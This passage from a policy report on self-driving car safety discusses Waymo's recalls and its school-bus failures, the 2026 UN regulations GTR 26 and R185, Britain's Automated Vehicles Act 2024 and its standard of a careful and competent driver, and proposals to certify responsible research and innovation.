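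On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed lanes. Waymo was still working on a repair for that problem, so it kept the cars off freeways in the meantime. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. In May, a car stopped at a junction when an officer signalled, but something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. Waymo finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November.

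### A low injury rate and a broken rule

Waymo's benchmark for the 82% figure excludes freeways, so the freeway failures don't contradict it. The benchmark covers the ordinary streets where school buses stop, but a fleet could illegally pass stopped buses for years without visibly changing its injury rate.

Suppose a hypothetical fleet meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles and illegally passes one in a hundred. Over 271 million miles, it would meet about 27,000 buses and illegally pass 271 of them. If one in a thousand of those passes hit a child, the expected number of children hit would be 0.27. The fleet's injury rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.671 crashes per million miles, a change far too small to detect. But a parent who drove this way and met a stopped bus on every school run would illegally pass one about twice a year.

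Few illegal passes of school buses injure anyone, partly because a child may look before crossing or the bus driver may hold the children back. The rule exists for the occasions when nobody else prevents the accident, so waiting for the injury rate to rise would mean waiting for those accidents to happen.

Such failures are harder to dismiss as isolated mistakes because Waymo's cars share software. When one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver will probably read it correctly, but on 18 May seven Waymo cars made the same kind of error. Shared software also means that a good update can correct the whole fleet at once.

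Crash statistics leave out failures that don't involve a collision. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026). A delay like that could lead to a death.

Waymo believed that its updated cars handled school buses better than people do. An investigator testing this would need the number of illegal passes per stopped school bus encountered, both for Waymo's cars and for human drivers on the same streets. Illegal passes per mile would be a poor substitute, because cars drive most miles without meeting a school bus.

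## The UN regulation on automated driving systems of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body known as WP.29, adopted two sets of rules for self-driving vehicles. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) and UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) contain the same technical requirements but belong to different treaties. They legally require practices that companies such as Waymo had largely adopted voluntarily, including safety cases and monitoring after release. Neither text relies mainly on pass-fail tests, so much depends on the people who examine the evidence.

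### Two treaties and one date

R185 belongs to the 1958 Agreement, whose 62 parties recognise one another's approvals. GTR 26 belongs to the 1998 Agreement, which leaves each country to write the rules into its own law. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, from CTV News, reports that the United States, Canada and China are not parties to the 1958 Agreement, so WP.29 had to vote twice to cover all the large car markets.

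Twelve parties to the 1998 Agreement, including the United States, China, the EU and Russia, established GTR 26 by consensus, and three others abstained, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

R185 will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless at least 13 of the 62 parties (more than a fifth) object before then. The United Nations (2026) sent governments the formal notice on 30 July, which gave them six months to object. An official of the working party that drafted the regulation also gave reporters the January 2027 date, but UN News (2026) incorrectly reported that it would take effect in roughly a month. A government can accept the regulation and put off applying it.

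The EU incorporates UN regulations into its type-approval system either as requirements or as alternatives to EU legislation, according to the European Commission (2025). R185 could therefore become a second route to approval in Europe, alongside the EU's 2022 regulation.

### A competent and careful driver

Both texts require the automated driving system (ADS) to be free of unreasonable risk and to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". This seems stricter than the EU regulation, which compares the car with manual driving in general, including by people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo's injury record could meet the EU standard on ordinary streets, if its human benchmark is fair, but it is not enough to judge whether Waymo meets the UN standard, because nobody has the necessary figures for careful drivers.

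GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance on the phrase "competent and careful driver". Manufacturers should explain how they determined what such a driver would do, taking account of national differences. They may use a model driver, analyse good driving behaviour or combine several approaches, and the guidance does not favour any of these options.

The choice of model driver can decide whether a crash counts as a failure. Suppose one company's model driver reacts in 0.75 seconds and another's in 1.5 seconds. At 50 km/h, the slower model travels about 10 metres farther before braking. If a child runs into the road and is hit, the first company may have to count the collision as a failure, while the second can call the same collision unavoidable. A similar phrase in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act has also caused dispute.

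*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) examines what regulators mean by "safety" and "risk", including in the EU regulation and Germany's implementing rules. It warns that differing and often unstated meanings can cause problems, and recommends ways for regulators to improve their terms. It also notes arguments that both concepts should cover legal and ethical matters as well as physical harm. Under this broader meaning, illegally passing a stopped school bus is a safety failure even if nobody is hurt.

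In May 2026, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the UN definition of "other road users". Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group agreed to discuss it further. The definition could affect small animals such as hedgehogs, because the EU regulation calls an object "passable" if a car can roll over it without unreasonable risk to its occupants or other road users.

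### What the car must do

The UN texts also require particular kinds of behaviour. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American car industry's trade group, quoted several of these requirements from the draft in comments to the US regulator, NHTSA. One is that the ADS "shall comply with traffic rules".

After a collision, the car must remain stationary unless a road safety agent directs it to move. This rule would have prohibited the Cruise taxi's attempt to pull over in San Francisco. The industry group objects that in many parts of America such an agent may take a long time to arrive. A car stopped in a lane with moving traffic is dangerous too, but the Cruise car moved before anyone could have checked underneath it.

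The group objects mainly to the requirement that the driving behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause collisions". It argues that no system can meet an absolute ban, given blocked sensors, unpredictable road users and the distance a car needs to stop. This is only partly convincing, because a car that somebody else hits has not necessarily caused the collision. Cases where the cause is disputed are harder, such as a robotaxi that stops on a freeway for no good reason and leads two other drivers to collide.

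### From a formula to an argument

UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier regulation, provides an example of a fixed test. It has been in force since January 2021 and covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. It originally applied only up to 60 km/h, and WP.29 later raised the limit to 130 km/h.

The regulation gives a formula for cut-ins. If the car is closing on the vehicle that cuts in at v metres per second, it must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision, in seconds, is more than

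v / (2 × 6) + 0.35.

The first term is the time to collision at which braking at 6 metres per second squared is just enough to avoid a collision, and the second allows 0.35 seconds for the system to respond. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. The car therefore fails if the vehicles collide when the gap is 13 metres, but the formula does not require it to avoid a collision when the gap is 11 metres. The rule also assumes that the other vehicle holds a steady, lower speed and that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

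Any competent laboratory can apply this rule and should get the same result. But the rule covers only one manoeuvre on one kind of road, and it leaves out what happens afterwards, such as the rear-end crash that followed Autoware's hard braking in simulation. On city streets, regulators would need similar formulas for cyclists, roadworks, ambulances and the many combinations of them. Regulation No. 157 also required an audit and documents about the system's safety, so this kind of evidence was not new in the 2026 texts.

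The EU regulation of 2022 lies between the two approaches. The European Commission included fixed scenarios for following another vehicle, cut-ins, parking and motorway driving, along with principles for judging simulations and rules for in-service reporting. In the original text, it also suggested an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By the same reasoning as the RAND calculation, a company would need about 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 miles an hour, to show with 95% confidence that it met this limit. It would therefore have to rely on other evidence before launch.

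In March 2026, Japan's representative told WP.29 that the UN texts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft sets no single performance figure. This approach lets an authority ask about dangers that no standard test includes, and makes it harder for a manufacturer to pass by tuning its car to a known list of tests.

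### One manufacturer's approval

Suppose a company seeks approval under R185 for a driverless taxi that operates on city streets at up to 50 km/h, in rain but not in snow. The authority audits the company's safety management system to see how the company finds and controls risks throughout the taxi's life, including risks that come from suppliers. For example, the company needs a process for learning when the camera maker changes the cameras' software and for deciding what to retest. Uber had no formal safety plan before the Tempe crash and would have struggled with such an audit.

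The company also has to test the taxi in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Simulated results count only if the company can show that its simulation is credible. An amendment made shortly before the vote requires the company to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, the set of programs that produce the result (GlobalAutoRegs lists the change). Suppose the taxi's simulated cameras match the real ones in rain and overcast light, but nobody has compared them in low sun. Simulating a thousand cyclists in low sun would then provide only weak evidence, and the company would have to document that limitation and test the case on the track.

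The draft included questions about the qualifications of individual people working on the simulation. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers this excessive and would rather regulators judged the simulator's results. It also objects that the draft sets no threshold for sufficient validation, which could leave a company testing indefinitely. A statistical tolerance for the difference between simulated and real failure rates could serve as that threshold, but someone would still have to choose the tolerance.

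The company collects its evidence in a safety case, which must also describe the taxi and explain how it responds to failures. An independent reviewer must review the safety case, but the draft did not specify whether that reviewer had to come from outside the company. The industry group wants to allow internal reviewers who are sufficiently separate from the development team. That would be cheaper and protect trade secrets, but an employee may find it harder than an outsider to recommend delaying a launch.

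The authority then assesses the safety case and can run confirmatory tests. It chooses these based on what the taxi does, where it operates and the claims in the safety case. If the company claims that the taxi always yields to cyclists when turning, the authority might send a dummy cyclist down the cycle lane at an unusual speed. According to a European Commission proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, authorities may also run these tests in simulation, provided that the tests stay within what the toolchain can do.

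A few confirmatory tests can expose a false claim, but they cannot establish that the failure rate is low. The authority's tests therefore mainly check whether the company's much larger body of evidence is credible.

Once approved, the taxi must carry a data recorder so that investigators can reconstruct safety-relevant events. The draft did not specify which "authorized entities" could read the data or what legal process they must follow. The company must also keep monitoring the fleet, report serious occurrences and send periodic reports.

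Serious occurrences are hard to define. The draft's thresholds included an injury that needed medical attention and damage that required a tow. The industry group points out that buying a bandage at a pharmacy might count as medical attention, and that a car with a broken sensor might need towing after a trivial bump. Jang's analysis of American crash reports supports the complaint about towing. Neither threshold would cover a taxi that drives into a closed lane without hitting anyone, so regulators would have to learn of such failures in other ways.

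Regulators have little experience of using this information. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) described the assessment of automated vehicles in use as still conceptual rather than operational. Ordinary periodic inspections can find worn brakes, but they are not designed to detect whether a software update has made a car worse at recognising roadworks.

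### Cars that keep learning

An approval would mean little if the taxi could retrain itself on the road. According to a UN working paper on AI, which is separate from the regulation, regulated safety systems do not train incrementally in the field. Retraining produces a new version, which needs fresh verification, validation and assessment before the manufacturer releases it under UN Regulation No. 156 on software updates (GlobalAutoRegs).

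The working paper rules out a car that changes its own behaviour between assessments, but a company can still retrain the network at its own premises and send out the result. This restriction keeps the evidence tied to a known version, but it does not determine how much new evidence each version needs. Asking for too little could let a harmful update through, while asking for too much could leave cars on the road for months with a fault that the company already knows how to fix.

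### Who can judge the evidence

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation told NHTSA that no jurisdiction had the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth proposed in the draft. Its members have a reason to stress the difficulty, because they would benefit from lighter scrutiny, but regulators have run into the same problem. A workshop on virtual testing in other UN vehicle rules, which used R185 as a model, listed the qualifications of authorities and technical services among the unresolved issues, along with levels of credibility and the treatment of uncertainty (GlobalAutoRegs). An assessor needs to know enough about machine learning, statistics, simulation and vehicle engineering to challenge the people who built the car, and manufacturers can usually pay more for those skills.

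Two competent assessors could also reach different decisions that are both defensible under the regulation. One might accept the taxi company's internal reviewer and its model driver's 1.5-second reaction time, while the other might insist on an outside reviewer and a shorter reaction time. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir expects uniform requirements to prevent fragmented national approaches. They will do so only if authorities apply them in roughly the same way.

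Mutual recognition makes inconsistency between authorities more serious, because the most lenient one could in effect decide for everyone. When Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for authorities also applied to countries that receive an approval, Britain's representative replied that they applied only to those granting one (GlobalAutoRegs). A receiving country may therefore lack the expertise to notice a poor decision made elsewhere.

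One possible remedy is to let other countries object beforehand. A 2026 proposal for lane-keeping systems would require an authority to notify the other countries concerned at least 30 days before granting an approval that covers several territories. It would also provide time for review and a procedure for disputes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the carmakers' association OICA and the suppliers' association CLEPA oppose compulsory notice but would support sharing documents during the approval process. Thirty days is little time to study a safety case, though it may be enough to spot an obviously weak one.

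WP.29's experts are also writing guidance to make decisions more consistent. The draft described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) covers what evidence to provide and how manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies should interpret the requirements. It includes reporting templates and advice on structuring safety cases and choosing confirmatory tests, but adds no new obligations. Two authorities that follow it could still require different amounts of evidence.

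The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, regards the regulations as the start of an evolving framework rather than "the definitive validation of this technology" (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)). The drafting group expects at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs). The agenda for its December 2026 meeting includes end-to-end systems and how to assess a competent and careful driver.

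### The United States and China

The United States voted for GTR 26, but the text fits badly with the American system of objective standards and self-certification. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that reviewing a safety case before a car goes on sale amounts to type approval, which NHTSA has no legal power to carry out. The Alliance still urged the government to vote for the text, because companies want to sell the same car in many countries.

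The group suggests that NHTSA could turn the measurable requirements into safety standards and put the safety case into a separate regulation on documents and reporting, which officials would enforce through audits. This fits American law better, but an audit after launch might find a bad argument only once the cars were carrying passengers. Measurable standards may also not come soon, since NHTSA wrote in January 2025 that the data, methods and metrics to support them did not yet exist.

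Lawsuits are a further difficulty because people who sue a company in America can often obtain its internal documents, which would include the safety case and incident reports. The industry group wants protection against courts treating a company's internal safety analyses as admissions. It has an obvious interest in this, but the problem is real, because a safety case is most useful when the people writing it record their doubts, and a company's lawyers might advise them not to.

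China has moved faster, with a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, that covers automation at levels 3 and 4. China published it on 30 July 2026, and it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later (GlobalAutoRegs). In January, China's representative told the UN working party that the national rules were based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions.

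Some of these provisions cover what the car does when it can no longer continue. If the person in a level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes and stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, or stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. It must switch on its hazard lights, and the automation must stay off until someone restarts the vehicle. Requirements like these are easier to check than a safety case, but they still need exceptions for cases like Cruise's, in which pulling over was the wrong response.

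## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act: how safe is safe enough, and who answers for failure

However accurately a crash rate is measured, someone must still decide whether it is acceptable and who should answer for the crashes that happen. Britain's Parliament has made some of those decisions in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The Act followed a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform. Many of the Act's details depend on regulations the government has yet to write.

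### The self-driving test

A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if its maker intends it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously only if equipment controls it and nobody is watching it or the road in order to intervene at once. A car that needs a watchful operator, like Uber's in Tempe, cannot pass, however well it drives. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The test applies only to the places and conditions in which the car is meant to drive itself, in effect its ODD.

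The transport secretary can authorise a single vehicle or a whole type. The authorisation states where the car may drive itself and whether it must carry a person who can take over. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must take general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the test. The company must be reputable, financially sound and competent. If no such person is required in the car, a licensed operator must also detect and deal with problems during the journey.

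A self-driving car commits a traffic infraction when it does something that would be an offence, or lead to a penalty charge, if a person were driving. After a single infraction, the transport secretary can suspend the authorisation, fine the company or order it to prevent a repetition. A company could therefore face action over a robotaxi that illegally enters a closed lane, even if the car hits nobody and the fleet has an excellent injury record. The transport secretary can also order the company to compensate road users for inconvenience, which might cover drivers stuck behind a stalled robotaxi. The transport secretary doesn't have to use any of these powers, and can do so only after finding out about the infraction.

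### The person in the driver's seat

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls a person who could take control of an authorised car, but is letting it drive itself, the user-in-charge. That person commits no offence if the car drives badly. If the car breaks the speed limit while driving itself on a motorway, for example, the user-in-charge isn't liable for speeding, but can still be prosecuted for being drunk, because the immunity covers only the way the car is driven.

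She has to stay fit to drive because the car may signal her to take over. If it gives her ten seconds and she does not take over, her immunity generally ends when the time is up. The car must still respond safely to her failure to act, and she remains protected if an offence results from its failure to do so. If she does take over and the car's earlier error causes an offence moments later, she is protected as long as her own driving met the standard of a careful and competent driver.

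To rely on the immunity, she must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time, which will often require data from the car. Insurers need the same data to handle claims, and Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes access to it as one of the most significant unresolved issues.

### Candour and investigation

Under the Act, a company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or fails to provide safety information it is required to give, even while it is still seeking authorisation. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. It rises to 14 years if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone.

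A company cannot go to prison, so the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also makes individuals liable, including senior managers who consent to the offence and anyone the company has nominated to be responsible for the information. A company or nominated person can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable precautions. Written reports like Cruise's, which left out the dragging, are an obvious target for this offence, but how much a company must disclose without being asked will depend largely on the regulations.

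Separate inspectors will investigate incidents without assigning blame, as Britain already does for air, rail and marine accidents. They can examine near misses as well as crashes, demand documents and interview a witness before the police do. Their reports can't give an opinion on who was to blame, but may include findings from which readers can infer it. Engineers may be more willing to explain a mistake to someone who isn't building a case against them. That could depend on whether courts can later use what they say, which the Act leaves to regulations.

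### Where the law stood in late 2026

No car in Britain can be authorised as self-driving yet, so nobody can be a user-in-charge and no company has become an authorised self-driving entity. The transport secretary must first issue a statement of safety principles, and Parliament must approve it. The government published a draft on 17 June 2026 and consulted on it until September. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (Lightwood, 2026) reports that the final version should go to Parliament in 2027. The full framework is expected in late 2027, according to a summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026).

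A separate permit scheme for passenger services opened on 15 May 2026 and allows trials without a driver. But Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* on 4 September that no operator had completed even the scheme's first stage in London. Uber and the British company Wayve had begun carrying paying passengers there on 3 September, using minicab licences. A licensed driver sits at the wheel and remains legally responsible for the car. Waymo is also testing in London and plans to open to the public in 2027, according to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*.

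The government has moved faster on advertising. In July it laid regulations before Parliament that reserve words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" for authorised or listed vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) explains that "robotaxi" is not a reserved term, though using it could still break a general ban on confusing marketing.

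### A careful and competent driver

The Act requires the safety principles to aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer overall through their use. The draft sets the minimum at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers. This matches the UN standard and is stricter than requiring cars to be as safe as the average driver.

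The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes the disagreement over which safety standard to choose. The Law Commissions offered three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. People agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about the rest. When a previous government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. In six public workshops held for the department, people supported the standard more once they understood that it was higher than average, but they often found "careful and competent" ambiguous.

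The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Trials in Britain are too small to show whether a car meets such a target, police collision records are unreliable in some areas, and the results would arrive too late to inform the decision to authorise the car.

British figures support this reasoning for serious injuries but less clearly for minor collisions. Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir (2019), in *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads*, thought the public would want the collision rate at least halved. They reported one serious injury per 12.6 million miles and one insurance claim per 75,000 miles in 2016. To show with 95% confidence that its cars had less than half the human rate of serious injuries, a company would need about 75 million miles without one. A hundred cars each driving 50,000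 miles a year would take 15 years to cover that distance. To show the same for insurance claims, they would need only about five weeks of driving without a claim. A target for claims would therefore be practical, though having few minor collisions would not guarantee few serious injuries.

The draft instead lists ten principles, mostly about behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and acting predictably. Government agencies have adapted driving examiners' framework to assess automated vehicles, initially for commercial pilot schemes. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* supports this approach on behalf of the technology industry and asks for more guidance on applying it.

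The department assumes that cars that behave like careful drivers will be equally safe. That assumption works reasonably well for people, because an examiner who watches a learner handle three roundabouts can infer a good deal about how they will handle a fourth. But software may handle a thousand roundabouts perfectly and then freeze when another car edges in at one particular angle, as Autoware did in simulation.

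### Fewer deaths, but more pedestrians killed

A car can also be safer overall but more dangerous to some people. In 2017 a German government ethics commission concluded that automated driving should be licensed only if it promises a "positive balance of risks", meaning less harm than human driving. A stricter rule would require that no group of road users be worse off.

Suppose two automated fleets replace human drivers over the same distance. Both protect their occupants well but sometimes fail to detect pedestrians at night. The expected deaths are as follows.

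| | Occupants | Pedestrians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human drivers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Careful and competent drivers | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Fleet A | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| Fleet B | 5 | 43 | 48 |

Whether each fleet passes depends on the standard.

| Standard | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer deaths than average drivers would cause | Pass | Pass |
| Positive balance of risks, by total deaths | Pass | Pass |
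| No more deaths than careful and competent drivers would cause | Fail | Pass |
| No group worse off than with average drivers | Fail | Fail |

Fleet B meets the careful and competent standard on total deaths, although it kills more than twice as many pedestrians as careful drivers would. An examiner who watched it approach people in the dark might well fail it, so judging how it drives can reveal a problem that the total doesn't show. The German commission's rules can also be read more strictly than the table suggests, because the commission said that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved. However, it was discussing unavoidable accidents rather than fleet statistics.

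Principle 6 of Britain's draft is to "improve road safety in Great Britain for all", but its explanation calls only for cars to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". The draft does not define "disproportionate", so it is unclear whether it allows fleet A, which raises pedestrian deaths by 12.5%, or fleet B, which raises them by 7.5%. Ministers had earlier planned a stronger principle, which both fleets would fail. It would aim to ensure that automated vehicles do not adversely affect vulnerable road users, according to PACTS (2024), Britain's Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety.

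Under Principle 7, cars should interact safely with all road users, which includes "being considerate" around pedestrians, cyclists and others at risk. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, the lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne object that this wording sounds weaker than the careful and competent standard. Their firm also asked that cars be required to take active steps to minimise risk, rather than only seek to minimise it.

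### The cost of waiting

Setting a high safety standard may also lead to more deaths, because human drivers go on killing people while automated cars improve. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made this argument in 2017. They modelled American road deaths if automated cars went on sale once they were 10% safer than the average driver, and if sales waited until the cars were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives over the long term in every future they modelled, and over half a million more in some.

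The case for releasing automated cars early depends largely on whether using them makes them improve faster. Suppose human drivers kill 1,600 people a year and automated cars could take over a quarter of the driving, which accounts for 400 of those deaths. Cars that are 10% safer would save 40 lives a year, while cars that are 90% safer would save 360. If releasing the cars at 10% safer lets them reach 90% after five years instead of ten, it saves 2,000 lives over the decade compared with waiting until they reach 90%. If they stay at 10% for the whole decade, it saves only 400.

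Regulators would also have trouble applying the 10% threshold. By RAND's mileage calculation, it would take around 20 billion miles of driving to show that a car's fatality rate is 10% lower than that of human drivers. A regulator would therefore have to act on a prediction, and a car that seems 10% safer could turn out to be 10% more dangerous. A bad crash might also turn the public against the technology and delay its benefits.

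In the British draft, the Department for Transport accepts part of Kalra and Groves's reasoning, arguing that requiring more than careful and competent driving would delay the cars and their benefits. But it rejects their lower threshold, because a car 10% safer than the average driver could still be worse than a careful driver.

Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen object to relying on net statistics at all. They argue that a lower death toll cannot excuse negligent driving or an unfair distribution of risk. A court would not excuse a driver who ran a red light and killed someone just because that driver had prevented other crashes. In their view, an automated driver should owe other people the same duty of care as a human driver, and the manufacturer should be liable when the automated driver breaches it.

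Kalra and Groves could reply that more people will die if strict rules keep safer cars off the road, and that those people matter as much as the victims of negligent software. This is a strong objection to keeping a whole fleet off the road because of one mistake. It is a much weaker objection to requiring a company to fix a known fault or stop using its cars where the fault is dangerous, since that may preserve most of the safety benefit.

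Overall road safety is one of the aims of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act. But careless driving is an offence in Britain, so a car that drives carelessly commits an infraction even if its fleet has saved hundreds of lives. The transport secretary can restrict the car to safer conditions instead of withdrawing it.

### Safe enough for whom?

Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy, argued in 2021 that engineers alone cannot settle what is "safe enough". He interviewed self-driving car developers and drew on workshops with members of the public. Some developers treated safety as something to demonstrate with numbers, while others focused on how to design and test the system. The workshops also raised the question of what the cars were for. Stilgoe concluded that asking how safe is safe enough leads to asking what the cars should be safe enough for, and for whom.

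People might accept some risk from a service that takes disabled people to hospital but reject the same risk from one that mainly draws passengers away from buses. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) notes that the vehicles on trial are not wheelchair accessible and that driverless cars could delay buses. The committee also doubts that safety results from American cities will apply to London's complicated streets.

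Londoners have some influence over these questions, because the government cannot permit a driverless passenger service in the capital without the consent of Transport for London (TfL), the local transport authority. TfL has yet to publish guidance on how it will decide. The London Assembly Transport Committee wants the government to give TfL the power to license these services. Anyone can respond to consultations on the national safety standard, but these come after companies have made many of the design choices. Involving the public during development is a separate proposal.

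### Three gaps

In 2020, Simon Burton and colleagues, working across engineering, ethics and law, described three gaps in the assurance of autonomous systems. The Act deals with each gap differently.

They call the first a semantic gap, between what people intend the system to do and what its specification requires. The 40-metre rule that missed fast cyclists is an example. Parliament cannot close this gap by telling companies to be "considerate", since engineers still have to turn that word into distances, speeds and training data. However, the Act stops a company from relying on its specification as proof of safety. A car that follows the 40-metre rule and hits a fast cyclist may still fail the self-driving test, and the company must keep checking whether the car passes.

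The second is a gap in moral responsibility. We normally blame people for harm they could control and reasonably foresee. When a learned system makes a fatal mistake, the passenger may have had no control over it, and no engineer may have foreseen it. The Act identifies a company that must answer to the regulator, but this does not make anyone morally to blame. A dangerous driver who kills someone can go to prison for life, whereas a company whose car drives badly can face fines, orders and loss of authorisation under the Act.

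The candour offences narrow this gap because they punish people who knew about a danger and hid it, or who could have made the company disclose it. They do not cover the harder case in which everybody was honest and careful and the car still killed someone. It may be right that nobody goes to prison for that. The immunity does not protect the safety driver of a prototype, because she has to monitor the car and is therefore not a user-in-charge. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber.

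The third gap is liability, or who compensates the victim. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 largely closes it for insured self-driving cars. The insurer must pay for injuries the car causes, whether or not anyone was negligent, but can pay less if the victim was partly at fault.

The gap seems to remain for the robotaxis already carrying passengers in London. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) points out that the 2018 Act applies only when nobody has to control or monitor the car, so a car with a safety driver appears to fall outside it. If the driver was looking at a phone, the victim can claim that the driver was negligent. But if the driver was watching the road and the car swerved half a second before hitting someone, no driver could have reacted in time. The victim might then have to prove that the company was negligent or that its software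 was defective, which is much harder than claiming from an insurer.

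## Proposals to certify responsible research and innovation

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, regulators assess a car that its maker has largely finished. By then, engineers have chosen the vehicle, its sensors and the kind of streets it will serve, and changing any of them is expensive. Responsible research and innovation (RRI) involves asking about a product's effects and purposes earlier, while the answers can still change the design. Several standards and at least one certification programme now cover parts of RRI, but none certifies all of it.

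### Four dimensions, applied to a shuttle

In 2013, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten described four dimensions of responsible innovation: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. A team building a driverless shuttle between a railway station and a hospital, for example, could consider each of these in its work.

Anticipation means working out the project's possible effects, including unintended ones. For example, the shuttle might draw so many passengers from the ordinary bus that the council cancels the bus. Patients who relied on the shuttle would then be stranded whenever snow put the shuttle outside its ODD.

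Reflexivity means the team examines its own assumptions and motives. Because journey times are easy to measure, the team may have assumed that passengers care most about speed. It may have decided to run without an attendant because that impresses investors, even though frail passengers need someone to help them board.

Inclusion means involving affected people early enough for them to influence the design. For the shuttle, these people include wheelchair users, bus drivers, nurses on night shifts, and residents who will never ride it but must cross the road in front of it.

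Responsiveness means changing plans because of what the team has learned. If wheelchair users can't board alone, the team could redesign the ramp, keep the attendant or abandon the project. Without responsiveness, the other three dimensions have no effect on the shuttle.

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British funder, promotes a version of responsible research and innovation called AREA, which stands for anticipate, reflect, engage and act. The University of Manchester's *Responsible Research & Innovation and AREA* says AREA is most valuable at the planning stage. EPSRC recommends that all researchers commit to the principles, but deliberately doesn't prescribe how, and accepts that detailed consideration may sometimes be premature or unwarranted. This flexibility suits a funder that supports both pure mathematics and robotics, but an auditor would have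 almost no grounds for failing anyone.

### What makes a process certifiable

A useful certificate needs requirements that an auditor can check, agreement on what counts as evidence, and an assessor who is independent of the team being assessed. Failing must also have a consequence, such as losing a grant or permission to operate.

"The team shall involve the public" is too vague for an auditor to check. A better requirement for an autonomous shuttle would be that, before fixing its layout, the team lets at least ten wheelchair users try a full-size model, records every difficulty they have and publishes its response to each one. An auditor the team had not chosen would examine the records as evidence, and the city would withhold the shuttle's permit if they were inadequate.

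Many published standards don't contain requirements of this kind. Winfield and Studley (2023) explain in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* that organisations can conform to specifications, test methods and procedures, whereas guidelines offer information or options without requiring any particular action. An auditor would therefore struggle to disprove a company's claim that it followed a guideline.

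Standards are also voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. Britain's wiring standard, for example, is the most widely accepted way for electricians to show they comply with the law. An RRI standard could gain similar force if cities wrote it into their contracts with shuttle operators.

Under self-declaration, a company checks its own work and announces the result. Regulators usually do not later check a company's claim that its design process is ethical, although they do check vehicles that American carmakers have certified themselves.

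### Guidance, declarations and audits

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) has published two relevant workshop agreements, which interested parties draft and approve among themselves. CEN does not treat them as official standards.

CEN's *Ethics assessment for research and innovation* (CWA 17145, 2017) covers ethics committees and ethical impact assessment. Its stated scope includes setting requirements, but most clauses on impact assessment describe what a team "should" do. The assessment begins with nine questions on topics such as public safety, personal data, social justice and misuse, which the team answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The answers help determine how large the assessment should be. CEN suggests spending 1% to 10% of the project's budget on it, which would be €30,000 to €300,000 for a €3 million shuttle project.

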